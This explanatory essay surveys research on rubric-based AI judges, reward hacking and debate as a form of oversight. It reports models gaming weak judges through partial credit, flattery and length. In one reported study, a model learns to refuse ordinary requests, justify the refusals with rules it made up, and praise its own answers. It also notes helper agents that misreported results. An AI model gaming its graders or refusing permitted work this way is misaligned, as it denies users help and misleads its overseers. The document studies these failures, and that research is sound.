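Suppose someone asks a model how to remove a tick, and a judge scores the answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The judge may misapply a criterion, for example by giving credit for a warning that the answer doesn't contain. The rubric may omit or misstate an important criterion, such as whether the rest of the advice is true. Or the value of the advice may depend on later events, such as whether the person falls ill three weeks later.

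Using a better judge only fixes errors in applying the criteria. A judge that applies every criterion perfectly will still give full marks to an answer that meets them all but is dangerous in a way the criteria don't cover. No judge can tell from the answer what will happen in three weeks, either.

### Scoring an answer with a rubric

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions.

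1. A strong language model reads the question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria.
2. It labels each criterion "essential" (worth 1.0), "important" (0.7), "optional" (0.3) or "pitfall" (0.9). A pitfall criterion describes a mistake that the answer should avoid.
3. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion.
4. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria.

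Here is an invented rubric for the tick question, with a careful judge's verdicts on two answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip the tick close to the skin and pull steadily | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| See a doctor if a rash spreads in the next few weeks | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Clean the bite | 0.3 | Met | Met |
| Avoid advice to burn the tick off | 0.9 | Met | Met |

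Answer A scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76, and answer B scores 1.00. If A had told the reader to watch the bite, a careless judge might count this as the advice about a rash and raise A's score to 1.00. A better judge would return it to 0.76.

Now suppose B also includes the claim that nobody without a rash can have an infection. This is false, and it could persuade someone with a fever not to see a doctor. B still scores 1.00, because no criterion covers the claim. Adding the criterion "makes no false claims" would help, but that criterion is much harder to apply. A judge can tell whether an answer mentions a rash just by reading it, but needs medical knowledge to check every claim.

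### Gains from training with rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their most successful version, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10 instead of adding up weights. Compared with training on overall marks given without a rubric, this version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26.

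The GPQA result is smaller but more independent, because GPQA has an answer key. HealthBench also uses rubrics, which may favour a model trained to satisfy them.

In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 other conversations from it.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
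| Overall mark, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Reference answers helped a lot, with or without a rubric. The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than comparison with a reference answer, but the gap in its table is only 0.3 percentage points. A rubric with the same general criteria for every question also did poorly, because it left out what each question required.

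### How accurately judges apply one criterion

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges one criterion at a time. Each of its 3,486 test cases contains an instruction, a real answer from a model, and one criterion that the answer either meets or doesn't.

To build the test, the researchers had four models judge a large set of answers and dropped every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then judged the disputed criteria separately. If they now agreed, the case went into an easy set of 2,034. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read their arguments and gave verdicts. Cases on which these two agreed formed a hard set of 1,452.

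The table gives balanced accuracy on the hard set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% |

These figures understate accuracy in ordinary use, because the hard set contains only cases on which other judges had disagreed. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easy set. The top ranking of o3 is also doubtful, because o3 helped produce the labels. Two people who checked a sample of 160 labels from both sets agreed with 85.0% of them, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes are probably errors in the labels.

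Judges did better when they considered one criterion at a time. When GPT-4.1 gave reasons before its verdicts, it scored 82.2% this way and 70.4% when it went through the whole list at once. Without reasons, it scored 75.5% and 63.4%. But judging each criterion separately means that a rubric with 20 criteria takes 20 judgements. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of how models exploit rubrics in training, has the judge assess all the criteria in a single call, which takes less compute but is probably less accurate.

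The choice of judge can also change a benchmark score considerably. Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same set of answers. When the judges read the whole list and gave no reasons, the scores ranged from 55% to 80%. When they made separate judgements and gave reasons, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. If two models were scored by different judges, a ten-point difference between the models could come entirely from the judges.

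### Training against weak and strong judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the judge from faults in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and on science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria in medicine and 75.8% in science. The stronger judge agreed with it on 92.1% in both.

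Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and counted how often all three panel members rejected that credit.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, most of the later apparent progress in both subjects was false. The model had found errors in the judge's grading that it could exploit, so its score from the training judge kept rising after its score from the panel had levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

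Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated, as in the tick example. In 29%, the answer covered a related idea or the general topic but not the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the split among the three groups was nearly the same for both.

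Other studies report cruder tricks. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and unnecessary length. It also describes a testbed that gives a judge a known bias so that researchers can study how a model learns to exploit it.

Running a panel of large models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign within the model being trained. They had the model write answers after seeing the rubric, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The more the model has learned to follow the rubric, the smaller the difference. This measure closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and in every run it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training against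 a weak judge, but not to check whether the rubric has the right criteria.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%.

The panel also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7 without using the rubric.

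| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics may explain this pattern. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% was on criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or check that something is absent. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the "contains" criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became much longer and contained more false claims.

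It's easier to list what a good answer should include than to list all the ways it could mislead someone. Even HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics, puts 76.1% of the weight on what an answer contains.

The stronger judge removed some of the false credit and limited the damage, but the trained models were still worse than the original. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the stronger judge and 2.26 with the weaker one. (The 0.95 comes from a slightly different comparison than the 1.02 in the table.) In science, it fell by 0.31 with the stronger judge and 1.65 with the weaker one.

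This is good evidence that a higher rubric score can come with lower quality, but the cause is less certain. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with different weights, and ran each configuration only once. The panel may also like short answers more than patients do, although that wouldn't explain the fall in factual correctness.

### Answers that also fool the reference judge

Researchers who measure a judge's errors by comparing it with a better model assume that the better model is hard to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where this assumption failed.

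Liu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its marks from 0 to 9. Some of the small judges gave a mark immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. They then used the small judges to train other models and checked the results with the reference judge.

Models trained against the non-reasoning judges eventually got top marks from those judges, but their marks from the reference judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Models trained against the reasoning judges got high marks from both those judges and the reference judge, which looked like real improvement.

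The researchers read more than 100 answers from one of these models and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, justify the refusal with rules it had made up, and praise its own response. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn against this, but the judge still gave the answers high marks.

The trick also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, this 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6%, ahead of much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's difficult general requests. Two other models trained in the same way didn't reach comparable scores.

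Ordinary accuracy tests would not have shown which judges were safer to train against. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the reference judge. Giving the larger judge rubrics raised its score to 89.7, but the models trained against it still learned to exploit it.

A second judge therefore helps mainly by catching errors it doesn't share with the first, as with the correlated judges in Kohli's panel. The same caution applies to the three-model panel in the medical experiment. Reading a sample of the answers is a simple extra check, and in this case it exposed the problem immediately.

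### Two research papers and the people who knew the answers

Research is harder to judge because its value depends on choosing good questions and methods as well as on carrying them out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions from two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional money for computing. One author from each original paper then reviewed the result as if for a leading conference.

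Someone checking the work quickly would have found a lot to approve. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Their code could reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of hidden or misrepresented data in the papers. In five cases, helper agents invented or misreported results, but the main agent caught the error each time. The most lenient of the AI reviewing tools available to the agents recommended accepting early drafts.

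The original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the personas paper, the agent seemed to have hand-picked its main examples, and one of its measures might have been circular. In the other paper, the agent tested a few internal signals that might reveal unfamiliar data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". The conclusion covers every possible signal, so a few failed attempts can't prove it, just as failing to find a legal game that reaches a chess position doesn't prove that none exists.

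The agents had also received warnings from one of their tools, a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the faults the authors later raised, including the hand-picked examples, but it listed them alongside many minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again with a better method. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

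The AI reviewer correctly rejected both papers, but this doesn't show that it can judge research well, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Measuring its false reject rate would require giving it good papers as well.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent improved on the earlier run by using a real dataset with the kind of change it was supposed to detect. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no original contribution. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

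Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and the paper discloses this bias. The detailed objections are more convincing than the scores because other experts can check them. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews, but one of the two AI-written papers isn't public.

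Anonymous peer review avoids some of these biases but is very inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, reported all four of their attempts. Three failed before producing a finished paper, and one passed human and AI review at an experimental venue for papers with AI authors.

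### When the result comes years later

Even the original authors could judge the papers only as research reports. It may take years to find out whether a finding holds up and whether anyone uses it. The same is true of a business plan, a school reform or Wei's example of a new diet.

Suppose 60% of the research plans that look equally promising today will succeed. A judge that knows only today's evidence cannot tell them apart, so it will be right about at most 60% of them. A better judge may notice evidence that others missed, but once it has used everything available, the remaining uncertainty is about events that haven't happened yet. An honest verdict would then be a probability, which people can later compare with the results.

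If developers had to wait two years for the results of each of 500 training steps, the run would take a thousand years. They can use an early indicator instead, as doctors do when they measure blood pressure rather than waiting to see who has a heart attack. But a treatment can improve the indicator without improving the patient's health, so someone still has to check whether improving the indicator also improves health.

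The results are also incomplete if only approved plans go ahead, because the funding agency never learns whether the plans it rejected would have worked. It could fund a small random share of them, just as a tenth of AlphaGo Zero's games were played past the point of resignation to check whether resigning was justified. This is expensive, and it would be unacceptable for plans that could seriously harm people.

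### Does ease of checking predict what AI will master?

Wei argues that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. He calls this "verifier's law" and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He considers a task easy to verify if people agree on what a good solution is, and if checks take seconds, can run in parallel, closely track quality, and can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

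One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. A program can check any proposed arrangement and compare its size with the best so far, so a system can try huge numbers of them. Google's AlphaEvolve has found new results on problems of this kind. Wei also points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them.

The record of benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems, because people rarely build benchmarks for tasks that are hard to check, which leaves little to compare the successes with. One comparison, an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, fits Wei's claim fairly well, since the agents handled the engineering but not the open-ended research. But both of the agents' papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, which a program could check instantly. A particular model may not have learned to do a task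 even if the task is easy to verify and therefore may be easy to train for.

*The Verification Horizon* makes the opposing argument, mentioned earlier, that every verifier is only a proxy for what people want, because people can't state their intentions completely in advance. The paper also argues that, for coding agents, writing a complex solution has become easier than checking it reliably. In an online discussion of the paper, one contributor adds that when a model exploits a verifier, the exploit can reveal a requirement that nobody had thought to write down.

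The disagreement depends largely on what a check is supposed to establish. Wei says a layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works. That may be true of uploading a photo, but a layperson can't see whether the site leaks private messages or would fail with a million users. In the hexagon problem, the measured size is exactly what people want to minimise, so a solution can't exploit a difference between the measure and the goal.

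Both arguments can therefore be right. Wei predicts that models will become very good at whatever developers can easily measure. The proxy argument explains why what developers measure may not be what users need, as in the medical experiment, where the rubric scores rose and the answers got worse. Wei's condition that a check must closely track quality already excludes many such cases, but a developer may only discover that a check fails this condition after training a model against it.

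### Reducing a large claim to one small check

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to judge work that is too large or difficult for the judge to check directly. Two models argue for opposite verdicts, and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose a model claims that eight receipts total $90, but the amounts are $12, $7, $20, $5, $9, $14, $3 and $10, which add up to $80. The judge has time to look at only one receipt.

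1. The first model has to split its claim into two halves. It says that the first four receipts come to $44 and the last four to $46.
2. The opponent knows that the last four come to $36, so it challenges that half. The first model splits it into $23 and $23.
3. The opponent challenges the last two receipts. The first model says that they are for $3 and $20.
4. The opponent challenges the last receipt. The judge looks at it, sees $10 and rejects the claim.

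If a total is wrong and the two parts add up to it, at least one part must be wrong, so the opponent always has something to challenge. If the total is right, the first model can give the true amounts every time and survive any challenge. Checking a million receipts would take 20 rounds. As in the interactive proofs discussed earlier, the judge doesn't repeat the whole computation, but an opponent, rather than a random number, determines what gets checked.

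Irving and colleagues proved a much more general result. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can reach the right verdict on any question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory. Without an opponent, a judge who reads a single argument can only settle questions that have a short certificate. An opponent can choose the strongest objection at each point, so the judge only has to follow one line of argument instead of every possible line.

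The proof depends on three strong assumptions: the claim divides into smaller claims whose truth settles the larger one, the judge decides the last small claim correctly, and the opponent knows where the mistake is. If an argument has 1,000 steps and the one wrong step is too hard for either model to locate, an honest opponent that picks a step at random will find the mistake in about one debate in a thousand. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras address this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Their version of debate lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if small errors in estimating the smaller claims don't change the overall verdict much.

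Experiments have given mixed results. In a simple first test by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued about a story that the judge couldn't read. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) confirmed that debate helps when the debaters can see a text that the judge can't. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

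The models in these experiments are old, and every question had an answer key, which the researchers needed to measure accuracy. Open-ended work is less suited to debate because it rarely divides into small claims that settle the overall question. A debater could show a judge that the personas paper used hand-picked examples, and the judge could confirm it in a minute. The judge would still have to decide how much this matters, and the AI reviewer in that experiment found the same fault but gave it too little weight. A debater can also raise a danger that a rubric leaves out, if the judge is allowed to consider it, but neither debater can show the judge what will happen in five years.
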